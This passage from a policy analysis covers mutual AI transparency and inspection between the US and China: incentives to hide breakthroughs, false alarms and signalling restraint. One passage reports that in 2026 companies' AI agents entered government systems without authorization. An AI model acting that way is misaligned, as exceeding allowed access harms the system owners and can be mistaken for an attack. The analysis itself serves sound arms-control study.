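Because of this difference, each government could propose an exchange that sounded fair while giving up very little itself. Beijing could suggest that both countries' leading companies publish their weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot already do so, but OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their most valuable property. Washington could suggest that both countries list their large data centres. Reporters and local officials have already identified most of the American ones, so China would have to reveal considerably more.

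### What open weights leave hidden

Anyone with a model's weights can see its size and structure, run it with as much compute as they can afford, and retrain it to find out whether it has abilities that its developer tried to suppress. The weights alone do not show what data the developer used, which experiments failed, how much compute the work took, or whether the developer has a better model.

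An open-weight model therefore shows the minimum its developer can do, and that minimum may be out of date. Chinese open models trail the American frontier by roughly four months, but that figure compares release dates. If the Chinese company finished its model three months before releasing it and the American company only one month before, the real gap is two months. If the Chinese company waited one month and the American company six, the gap is nine months. Outsiders usually do not know how long either company waited.

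Open weights reveal even less about a state programme. A secret military laboratory could train its own system while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs, and those releases might make foreign analysts less suspicious. There is no public evidence that this is happening, but downloading more models could not rule it out. Companies may also stop publishing. Chinese developers release weights partly to win users, and one that achieved a breakthrough might prefer to keep it secret.

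### If one side is ahead

The value of mutual access also depends on which country is ahead. Suppose each set of inspections lets the visitors copy a tenth of the useful methods they lack, measured in months of progress.

If the United States is 20 months ahead, Chinese visitors gain two months, while American visitors gain almost nothing. The United States might still accept the loss if inspection made China less likely to sabotage American laboratories, but it would probably want something in return. China might also be reluctant because its officials, like the Soviet generals, may not want foreigners to see their weakness, in this case a shortage of chips.

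If the two countries are equally advanced, each may still have methods that the other lacks. If those methods are worth three months, each side gains about nine days from leaks, so the gains roughly cancel out. Both sides also learn whether the other is about to move ahead. Equal terms are easiest to agree on when the countries are level, although either side may fear that a small leak will put the other ahead.

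If China is secretly 10 months ahead, American visitors would learn methods worth a month of progress and, more importantly, discover that they are behind. China would then have the most to lose from inspections, even if it had no other reason to hide its lead. The United States, believing it was ahead, might not even ask for inspections.

If China refused inspections, Washington could not tell why. China might refuse because it was ahead, because it was behind, or because it feared that inspectors would help someone attack its data centres. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach while neither government is confident of its position than after one has accused the other.

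### Ways to even out the bargain

The simplest remedy is to give each country more of the access it lacks. American inspectors might make 20 visits a year to Chinese data centres, and Chinese inspectors five to American ones. In return, Chinese testers could run 20 sealed tests a year on unreleased American models, and American testers five on Chinese models. Each country would allow 25 visits and tests in all. But negotiators would have to decide how many site visits one model test was worth, and critics in each country would point to the half of the exchange in which their side gave more access.

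Schelling saw a general problem with small agreements, because a measure narrow enough for negotiators to judge its effects may be "intolerably biased" towards one side. He thought the biases would tend to cancel out in larger packages. Suppose that each measure benefits both countries by 1 but also shifts 3 from one to the other, and that each country is equally likely to be the loser. A single measure leaves the loser worse off by 2, so that country refuses it. The chance that one of the countries ends up worse off falls to 18 per cent in a package of nine such measures and about 11 per cent in a package of 25.

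Combining measures works only if they favour different sides. Adding more kinds of access to a Cold War package might have increased the American advantage, because the Soviet Union was more secretive about almost everything. AI suits Schelling's argument better, because a package could combine declarations of data centres, which would disadvantage China more, with tests of closed models, which would disadvantage the United States more. But a large package takes longer to negotiate, and Schelling warned that the analysis behind any measure could quickly become obsolete. He also saw some appeal in simple, across-the-board rules, because whom they favour depends largely on circumstances rather than on either side's bargaining skill.

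The country that gains more can also compensate the other. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state offers the monitored state a better settlement, but it will not concede more than it gains by avoiding conflict. China might open its data centres in exchange for lower tariffs or looser restrictions on chips. But more chips would strengthen the AI programme that the inspectors were there to monitor. Lower tariffs would not do so directly, but a later American president could raise them again after China had revealed where its data centres were.

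## Reasons to hide a breakthrough

An agreement on access is easy to honour while neither side has much to hide. If B's best model is about as good as everyone else's, B loses little by reporting truthfully. Suppose B's researchers then find a way to automate most of their own work. A would badly need to know this, but B could lose a great deal by disclosing it. B has the strongest reason to stay silent when A most needs the truth, so its past honest reports about ordinary models are weak evidence of what it would do then.

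### Motives for hiding and for telling

Secrecy makes a lead last longer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that even demonstrating that an idea works can increase competition. They cite the Soviet launch of Sputnik, after which Eisenhower hurried an American satellite programme he had treated as a low priority. By contrast, they note, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were, did not start programmes of their own.

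B may also fear a preventive attack, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. A rival that does not know about the breakthrough has no reason to launch one, and would not know where to look if it tried to steal the technology.

A third motive is bargaining. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite earlier work in which states keep their arms secret to get better terms in negotiations, even though this makes war more likely. If A thought the two countries were level, B could agree to cap the training of new models once it had the one it wanted. A company also worries that its own government might regulate the system or take it over.

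There are also reasons to reveal a breakthrough. A weapon cannot deter an attack if nobody else knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it. Companies want customers and investors, which partly explains why OpenAI showed what an unreleased model could do in mathematics. A leading country can also trade its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the country behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology.

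Fear of attack can lead B either to hide a breakthrough or to disclose it. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists both concealing AI facilities and offering transparency as ways to avert an attack on them. Transparency should appeal to B if the truth is less alarming than A suspects, and concealment if it is more alarming.

Governments sometimes disclose capabilities for reasons other than informing their rivals. Mahnken observes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal part of a new system so that rivals waste money on defences against something they only half understand. Jensen finds in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that states sometimes reveal secret capabilities in a crisis to make up for weakness on the battlefield. If B suddenly announced a breakthrough during a quarrel over Taiwan, A would have to consider whether B was trying to make it waste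 money or to compensate for military weakness.

### Capabilities that still work once known

Unlike a new tank, a secret way into an enemy's computers stops working once the enemy hears about it. Green and Long (2020) find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability in peacetime if they could replace it and if the rival would struggle to counter it.

Long explains the main example in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this ability secret because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war, and it expected the Soviet Union to fix the weakness easily if it found out. A spy ring in the US Navy revealed it to Moscow, and the Soviet Union began building longer-range missiles so that its submarines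 could stay near home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of this ability, and their admirals talked about it openly in Congress. They had become confident that Soviet shipyards would have real trouble building quieter submarines, and they wanted Moscow to see how hard it would be to compete.

In AI, a state would hide a stock of undiscovered flaws in a rival's software, because the rival could fix them if it found out. A very large data centre works just as well when everyone knows about it. So would automated research, which means B could reveal it under Green and Long's test. But their test is mainly about countermeasures, and A's best response to automated research might be to copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss this risk of technology spreading to others.

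Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a state can reveal some of what it has and hide the rest. A navy can show that it can hit distant ships while keeping the technical details secret. B could do the same with a sealed test of its model, though a striking result might still lead A's researchers to look for the method.

### How likely detection has to be

An illustrative calculation shows when hiding pays. Say that a hidden lead is worth 10 to B and a disclosed one 2, because rivals copy it. If A catches B hiding it, B loses the benefit and ends up at −20. With d as the chance of being caught, B gains by hiding when

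10(1 − d) − 20d > 2

This is true as long as d is below 8/30, or about 27 per cent. Changing one number at a time gives these limits:

| Change | Hiding pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| A hidden lead is worth 5 | 12% |
| A disclosed lead is worth 6 | 13% |
| Being caught costs 70 | 10% |
| Being caught costs nothing | 80% |
| A hidden lead is worth 100 | 82% |

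Policy could affect all of these numbers. A hidden lead is worth less to B if A's power grid and nuclear forces could survive whatever B built. A disclosed lead is worth more if B can prove it without giving away the method, or if other countries pay for access and promise not to sabotage the project. A and its allies could increase the penalty by agreeing in advance to cut off trade or chip sales to a country caught hiding a breakthrough. Better inspection would raise the chance of detection.

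The penalty is the least reliable of these tools, because a country with a large enough lead may no longer care about chip sales. Similarly, the last row of the table implies that an inspection system with a 50 per cent chance of success would deter B from hiding a modest advance but not one worth 100, which is the kind A fears most.

B's decision also depends on how long it must keep the secret. If A has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding out, the chance that it has done so is 26 per cent after six months and 30 per cent after seven. B would therefore hide the breakthrough if it needed six months to exploit it, but not if it needed seven. A sudden breakthrough is tempting to hide partly because the secret does not have to last long.

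### What silence proves

Silence from B can reassure A in the same way as an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose A begins with a 10 per cent estimate that B has a breakthrough. If the inspection regime would expose 80 per cent of breakthroughs, then silence leaves

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2 per cent

If the regime would expose only 10 per cent of them, A's estimate falls to about 9 per cent, so A learns almost nothing from silence.

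The exposure rate in this calculation must be the rate for breakthroughs that B is trying to hide. If B announces whatever helps sales and hides whatever would alarm a foreign army, A can't estimate that rate from the share of B's past discoveries it heard about. A may have heard about nine in ten of them simply because companies eagerly announce most of their advances. Ten months in which inspectors find nothing also don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence if the inspectors had the same blind spot each month.

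### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The treaty, which came into force in 1975, banned the development and production of these weapons but did not provide for inspections. Much of the programme operated under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of them in closed cities that Emery-Xu and colleagues say were missing from most maps.

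In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory, but some Western scientists found the Soviet story plausible, and the dispute continued until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to describe the programme to the West, defected in 1989. In the earlier example, a secret was likely to get out if 200 people each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. Biopreparat had far more people but kept its main secrets for about fourteen years, because staff knew only their own part and speaking out was dangerous. The chance of being caught was therefore low for years. The penalty was also mild, because when Washington and London did learn the truth, they mostly raised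 it with Gorbachev in private, partly to protect other negotiations.

Soviet leaders also had a motive that better transparency might have weakened. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but former members of the Soviet programme have said they believed the Americans were secretly continuing. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove it had stopped. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists cited the risk of the Americans catching up as a reason to put performance ahead of safety.

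The case may overstate how long an AI secret would last. A hidden biological weapon can sit in storage, but a company or government would want to use a powerful AI system, and the results might reveal it. An AI breakthrough might also need to stay hidden for only a few months.

### A company that does not tell its own government

B's negotiators might sincerely deny a breakthrough because the company that made it has not told them. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it reasonably likely that governments would end up controlling advanced AI or working closely with its developers. It lists secrecy as one of the few ways a private developer could avoid this, but says secrecy becomes less promising as government surveillance improves. A company might also fear that officials would delay a release or leak the news to a competitor.

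Telling one part of a government about a breakthrough does not inform the rest. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) say that very few American officials have a full picture of their country's secret military capabilities, and that these officials are usually senior and very busy. If a company briefed one intelligence agency, the diplomats answering A's questions might still know nothing.

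Legal duties in late 2026 depended mostly on compute, release or accidents. In January 2025, Trump revoked the US executive order that had required reports on very large training runs, and no general federal law replaced it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary.

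California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a duty to report a breakthrough. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But a research system that works perfectly is not an incident, and the developer itself assesses how dangerous its internal use might be. The emergency services office also has no part in negotiations with China.

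The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the figures in the earlier example were in billions of dollars, that fine would hardly change the result, and hiding would pay unless the chance of detection reached about 80 per cent. A company caught hiding a breakthrough would probably suffer more from lost contracts and angry employees than from the fine. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

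In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or after the developer knows that it will. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to do so up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the rules mainly cover models on the European market, and a company could use a system for its own research without putting it on sale. China's main rules on generative AI likewise cover services offered to the public, although Chinese officials have informal ways to find out what a company is doing.

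A reporting duty aimed at breakthroughs would need a different trigger, such as a large rise in the speed of research or a model passing a test of unaided research. It would also need a safe recipient, because companies would be more willing to report to an office that could not pass the method to competitors. But A would benefit only if that office could at least tell foreign governments that a breakthrough had happened.

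### What rivals do with the information

Researchers have used several formal models to study whether competitors take fewer risks when they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that they often take more. Each team in its model has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

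For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Range of skill (μ) | Teams know no one's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if that skill is low, so disaster is likely only when both teams are weak. If skill is public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are highly skilled. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information when the rivalry is bitter and skill varies widely. When the rivalry is milder and skill varies less, public information is safer than private, but it is safer still if teams don't know even their own skill.

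Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model, luck also matters, and a number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state half a unit ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1, and over 99 per cent if m is 10. They found that public information is less dangerous than private information unless a lead is very decisive. In the case they plot, the two are equally risky when m is 6, where a lead of half a unit wins about 95 per cent of the time. When m is lower, the main effect of openness is that states with very different scores see no point in cutting corners.

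AI leads currently last for months and change hands, so the AI race looks closer to the less decisive kind. But Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that races become more decisive as the path to success gets clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed and the American government was spending heavily. If AI follows this pattern, openness would be safest while the breakthrough is still far away.

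*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the calming effect of a wide gap. People playing an AI race game chose unsafe development more often under competitive pressure, even when the risk fell on them. A very high risk did make them more careful. The result suggests that a state might respond to news of a rival's large lead by taking more risks rather than giving up, although a game is a poor guide to how ministers behave.

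Neither theoretical model lets players hide information; they either have it or do not. Both models also treat the danger as an accident caused by the winner, so they cannot show whether openness would prevent sabotage or war.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and each sees the other's models only after a delay. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible if AI gets ahead of it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead before its rival notices. If safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development and the delay is six months, that lead equals three months of development at top speed.

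When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race no matter how quickly they can see each other's progress. When the risk is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace however long they take to see it. At intermediate levels of risk, they can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short. A firm can therefore benefit from committing to reveal its progress before release, for instance by admitting an embedded evaluator. It would have to commit early, because after a breakthrough it would have a reason to refuse.

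In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that cannot restart once they stop. They find that if each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, but it also gives each firm less to lose by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, some improvement in detection can therefore destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped immediately, and only much faster detection restores it.

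## When more visibility raises the danger

Better detection can undo an agreement to stop a race. It can also make an attack more likely, most simply by showing the observer that its rival is close to a decisive lead.

### When the fear is true

In the earlier example, A prefers war to peace once it puts the chance of B's breakthrough above 62.5 per cent. If its estimate is 40 per cent and it cannot look into B's laboratories, it waits. If it can look and always sees the truth, it has a 40 per cent chance of finding a breakthrough under way and attacking. But if A's estimate starts at 70 per cent, A attacks without inspection, and inspection gives B a 30 per cent chance of escaping attack. The same reasoning applies to cheap and reliable sabotage, where A's threshold is 12.5 per cent.

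| Kind of attack | A's estimate before looking | Chance of attack without inspection | Chance of attack with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| War | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Sabotage | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Sabotage | 40% | 100% | 40% |

These figures assume that A's estimates are right on average. If they are, inspection is dangerous when A is calm enough to leave B alone, and helpful when A is already frightened enough to act. A gains from inspection even when it makes war more likely. When A's estimate is 40 per cent, inspection raises its expected payoff from 34 to 40, because A no longer waits while B completes a real breakthrough.

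Ignorance may have prevented a war in the early years of the atomic bomb. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, President Harry Truman wrote himself a note about dropping one on Stalin. He knew that the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, but he did nothing to stop it. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) argues that Washington held back partly because it expected the Soviets to need a long time. They tested a bomb in 1949. American inspectors in Soviet laboratories might have discovered how little time was left and given Washington a reason to attack. Other accounts stress that the United States was unready for another war or had moral objections to one, in which case better information might have changed nothing.

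A later paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), models a state that watches another's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and attacks when success seems near. Some of the resulting wars may be mistakes. The model also implies that better monitoring can encourage a state to start a programme, possibly because an observer that trusts its monitoring has less reason to attack early, which makes the first stages of a programme safer.

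Accepting inspectors does not guarantee safety either. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* mentions more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes and says many of the targets were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. Israel, for example, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 even though inspectors had been visiting it. The programmes that most worry other states are likely to attract both inspections and attacks, so these cases do not show that inspection caused the strikes.

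The main argument for looking anyway is that A will probably learn the truth sooner or later. If A first hears of B's breakthrough when B uses it, the two governments have no time left to bargain. Ignorance is also dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

### Targets and bad days

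Some forces survive only because an enemy cannot find them. Schelling expected missiles to become accurate enough to destroy almost any target an enemy could locate, however much concrete protected it. Retaliatory forces would then have to hide or keep moving, and inspectors who always knew where they were would make them vulnerable again. He thought the United States had to search for ways to detect missile submarines, in case the Soviet Union discovered a method first, but should hope that no such method existed.

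In his 1960 essay, Schelling suggested that the two sides might even agree to give up some kinds of surveillance so that each could keep mobile missiles hidden on its railways. He had the same concern when he warned about satellites turning into targeting aids.

Inspectors might also learn when a country was temporarily weak. Hurricane winds once immobilized a very large share of the B-36 bombers on which the United States then mainly relied for retaliation. Suppose storms ground a bomber force on three days a year. An enemy who attacks on a random day has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding the bombers grounded, but one with observers at the airfields can wait for a storm. Schelling imagined the same problem with an epidemic among the crews, and concluded that neither side should know too much about the other's temporary weaknesses.

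Inspections can reveal when a laboratory is temporarily vulnerable. An inspector might learn that a data centre was running on its last backup generator, or that engineers had found a security flaw and needed two weeks to repair it. A thorough report on a laboratory's security would also help an attacker break in.

In one respect, the danger is smaller than it was with bombers. An enemy who destroyed the grounded B-36s might have escaped retaliation, but destroying B's data centres would leave B's nuclear forces intact. Inspection would make sabotage easier without making a disarming strike possible, unless B ran its military systems from the same buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites for this kind of reason, and describes this as highly feasible within one to two years.

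Delaying disclosure can also protect the host. Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident cameras, like those used by international nuclear inspectors, and having inspectors check them on site. If A's inspectors saw the recordings a week late, they could confirm that nobody had removed any chips, but they wouldn't learn that the cooling had failed that morning. B could likewise report security flaws only after repairing them. But the delay would have to be short, because a laboratory on the fast course described earlier could reach the danger point in a month.

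Under Mazarr's plan for restraint and resilience, the United States would be transparent but also hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure. If China did the same, each country would discover that the other was building sites it could not see into, which is what a secret project would look like. But dispersal need not be secret. Ten declared sites that can take over each other's work may be as hard to cripple as a few hidden ones, and they give a rival less reason for suspicion.

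### Most alarms can be false

Even good monitoring can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose A monitors 1,000 AI projects, of which 2 per cent are dangerous. If A catches 90 per cent of the dangerous projects but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will have 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 18 | 49 | 67 |
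| **Not flagged** | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27 per cent, are true. That share is too low for A to start a war in the earlier example, but well above the 12.5 per cent at which it would resort to sabotage. Without the monitor, A would see only a 2 per cent chance that any given project was dangerous, and would leave them all alone. The monitor might therefore lead A to sabotage 49 harmless projects to stop 18 dangerous ones.

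A second check can separate most of the dangerous projects from the harmless ones. If A tests the 67 flagged projects again with an equally accurate method, it should flag about 16 dangerous projects and only two or three harmless ones. A project flagged twice then has about an 87 per cent chance of being dangerous. For a project that passes the second check, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, which is low enough to prevent sabotage. But the two methods must make different mistakes, because the second check adds nothing if both wrongly flag the same unusual but innocent kind of research.

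A could also reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss dangerous projects more often. As in Schelling's warning-system model, B would bear the consequences of A's choice, and might itself become more suspicious if A reacted to everything.

Someone might also cause a false alarm on purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could generate elaborate deceptions that hide a state's true intentions or capabilities. A third country could use the same tools to fake evidence of a dangerous project in B. Schelling listed mischief by a third party as a possible cause of accidental war.

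### Proving that one is not attacking

After a false alarm, B has to convince A that no attack is under way. In one of Schelling's examples, American planes on a limited mission fly from the Mediterranean towards countries near the Soviet Union's southern border. On radar they might look like the start of an all-out attack. The United States could try to show that it was not doing the other things that would almost certainly accompany one, such as moving forces elsewhere in the world.

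In 2026 governments learned that companies' AI agents had entered government systems without authorization, which another state could have mistaken for a deliberate attack. The planned incident channel would let the accused government deny responsibility quickly, but a guilty government would deny it too. An innocent government could follow Schelling's approach and show that its forces were not on alert and that nobody was attacking the other country's military networks. This might prove that the intrusion was not the start of a war, but it would be weak evidence against spying or quiet sabotage, because neither requires visible preparation.

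Better evidence would have to exist before the accident. Schelling advised planning bomber flights so that the enemy could get true information from them if that suddenly became necessary. A company could similarly keep tamper-proof records of its agents' instructions and actions, and agree in advance which records foreign investigators could see. The records would still not be conclusive if investigators suspected the company had left some agents out.

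### Demonstrating restraint

None of this evidence will calm A if B really is about to gain a decisive lead. B would then have to persuade A that it will not use that lead to destroy A's independence. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this through what they call a strategy of restraint. The United States would keep developing AI but show its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it could.

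They see two main obstacles. The first is that power shifts, so a penalty that would restrain a country today may have little effect after a breakthrough. The second is that intentions change. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may become more aggressive once they can dominate others. If each election had a 20 per cent chance of bringing in a government that would abuse a decisive lead, the chance of getting at least one such government in three elections would be 49 per cent.

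Costly signals can make restraint believable, but only some kinds of cost work. In the earlier example, B would have 70 if it kept its promise to A, 90 if it broke the promise, and 25 after a war.

Suppose B tries to prove its sincerity by spending money now. An honest B gains 45 by avoiding war, and a B that plans to break its word gains 65. The dishonest B would therefore pay any price the honest one would, so A learns nothing from the payment. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about costs a state must pay later whatever it does.

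A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word works better. If the penalty for breaking the promise were greater than 20, B would keep it. Damage to its reputation might not be enough, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that could dominate them. B could instead hand over a deposit worth 25 and get it back only by keeping its word. But if the breakthrough made everything B could win ten times as valuable, B would gain 200 by breaking the promise, and the deposit would be too small to deter it.

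Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could place many of its chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host at the same time as the rival. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for automatic punishment. Under that deal, UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to prevent it.

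Another approach is to remove the option of attacking rather than increase the penalty for it, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, a country could build AI systems that refuse to help it overpower another state, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. An adversary would have to be sure that these guarantees worked and that the country had no other systems without them. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse. A weapon that cannot work inside a particular country's borders would be simpler than one that has to determine who started a war, because it only has to detect its own location.

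Some measures could start sooner, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, or giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. But signaling restraint can also cause alarm. If the United States suddenly tightened oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest expect the benefit to outweigh this risk, because the change would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

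They doubt that their measures could fully reassure adversaries that were sure the United States would gain such an advantage and wanted to use it against them. A credible commitment might still be possible in that case, but only with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic mechanisms today. They are more hopeful about reassuring adversaries that have doubts, a case they consider more realistic, but they do not claim that restraint is the best strategy available.

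The earlier thresholds show how doubt can prevent a war. Suppose A sees a 90 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 90 per cent chance that B will then get one, and a 90 per cent chance that B will then abuse it. The chance of all three is 73 per cent, so A would go to war. If B's signals cut only the last figure to 75 per cent, the total would fall to 61 per cent, and A would wait. To prevent low-risk sabotage such as hacking, however, B would have to cut the last figure to about 15 per cent. B's restraint may therefore prevent a war without stopping the hacking.

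### Limits and shared benefits

A limit on development requires less trust from A, because A does not have to guess how B's leaders would use a power they never acquire. *The Manhattan Trap* favours cooperation on such limits over a race. Limits could also make visibility safer. If B agreed to stop well short of the danger point, inspectors could report a violation while A still had time to protest or negotiate. Without a limit, inspectors might only watch B's lead grow until A felt it had to attack.

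B would lose much more by accepting a limit than by signaling restraint, since it would give up whatever the breakthrough was worth. B would also need to know that A had stopped. A limit would not eliminate false alarms either, especially if B's ordinary work kept it close to that limit.

Sharing the benefits of AI would let B go ahead while leaving A with less to fear. If A expected a share worth 20 after B's breakthrough instead of 10, it would go to war only if it put the chance of the breakthrough above 83 per cent. But A has to believe that B will share. If A were certain of the breakthrough and B promised A a share worth 30, A would still attack unless it thought B at least 75 per cent likely to keep its word.

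Bas and Coe explain why concessions of territory or other resources often fail to prevent this kind of war. A concession made before the new technology arrives does not stop the coming shift in power, so the weaker side will soon demand another. After the technology arrives, the weaker side can no longer threaten war to force concessions from the stronger side. If the technology would greatly change the balance of power, the concessions needed might threaten the survival of the state making them.

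The form of the benefit therefore matters as much as its size. B could cut off money or access to a model on B's computers at any time, but it could not take back a vaccine recipe or a method for securing A's power grid. Sharing the model weights with A would be even harder to reverse and would reduce the shift in power itself, but it would also give a second government a dangerous system.
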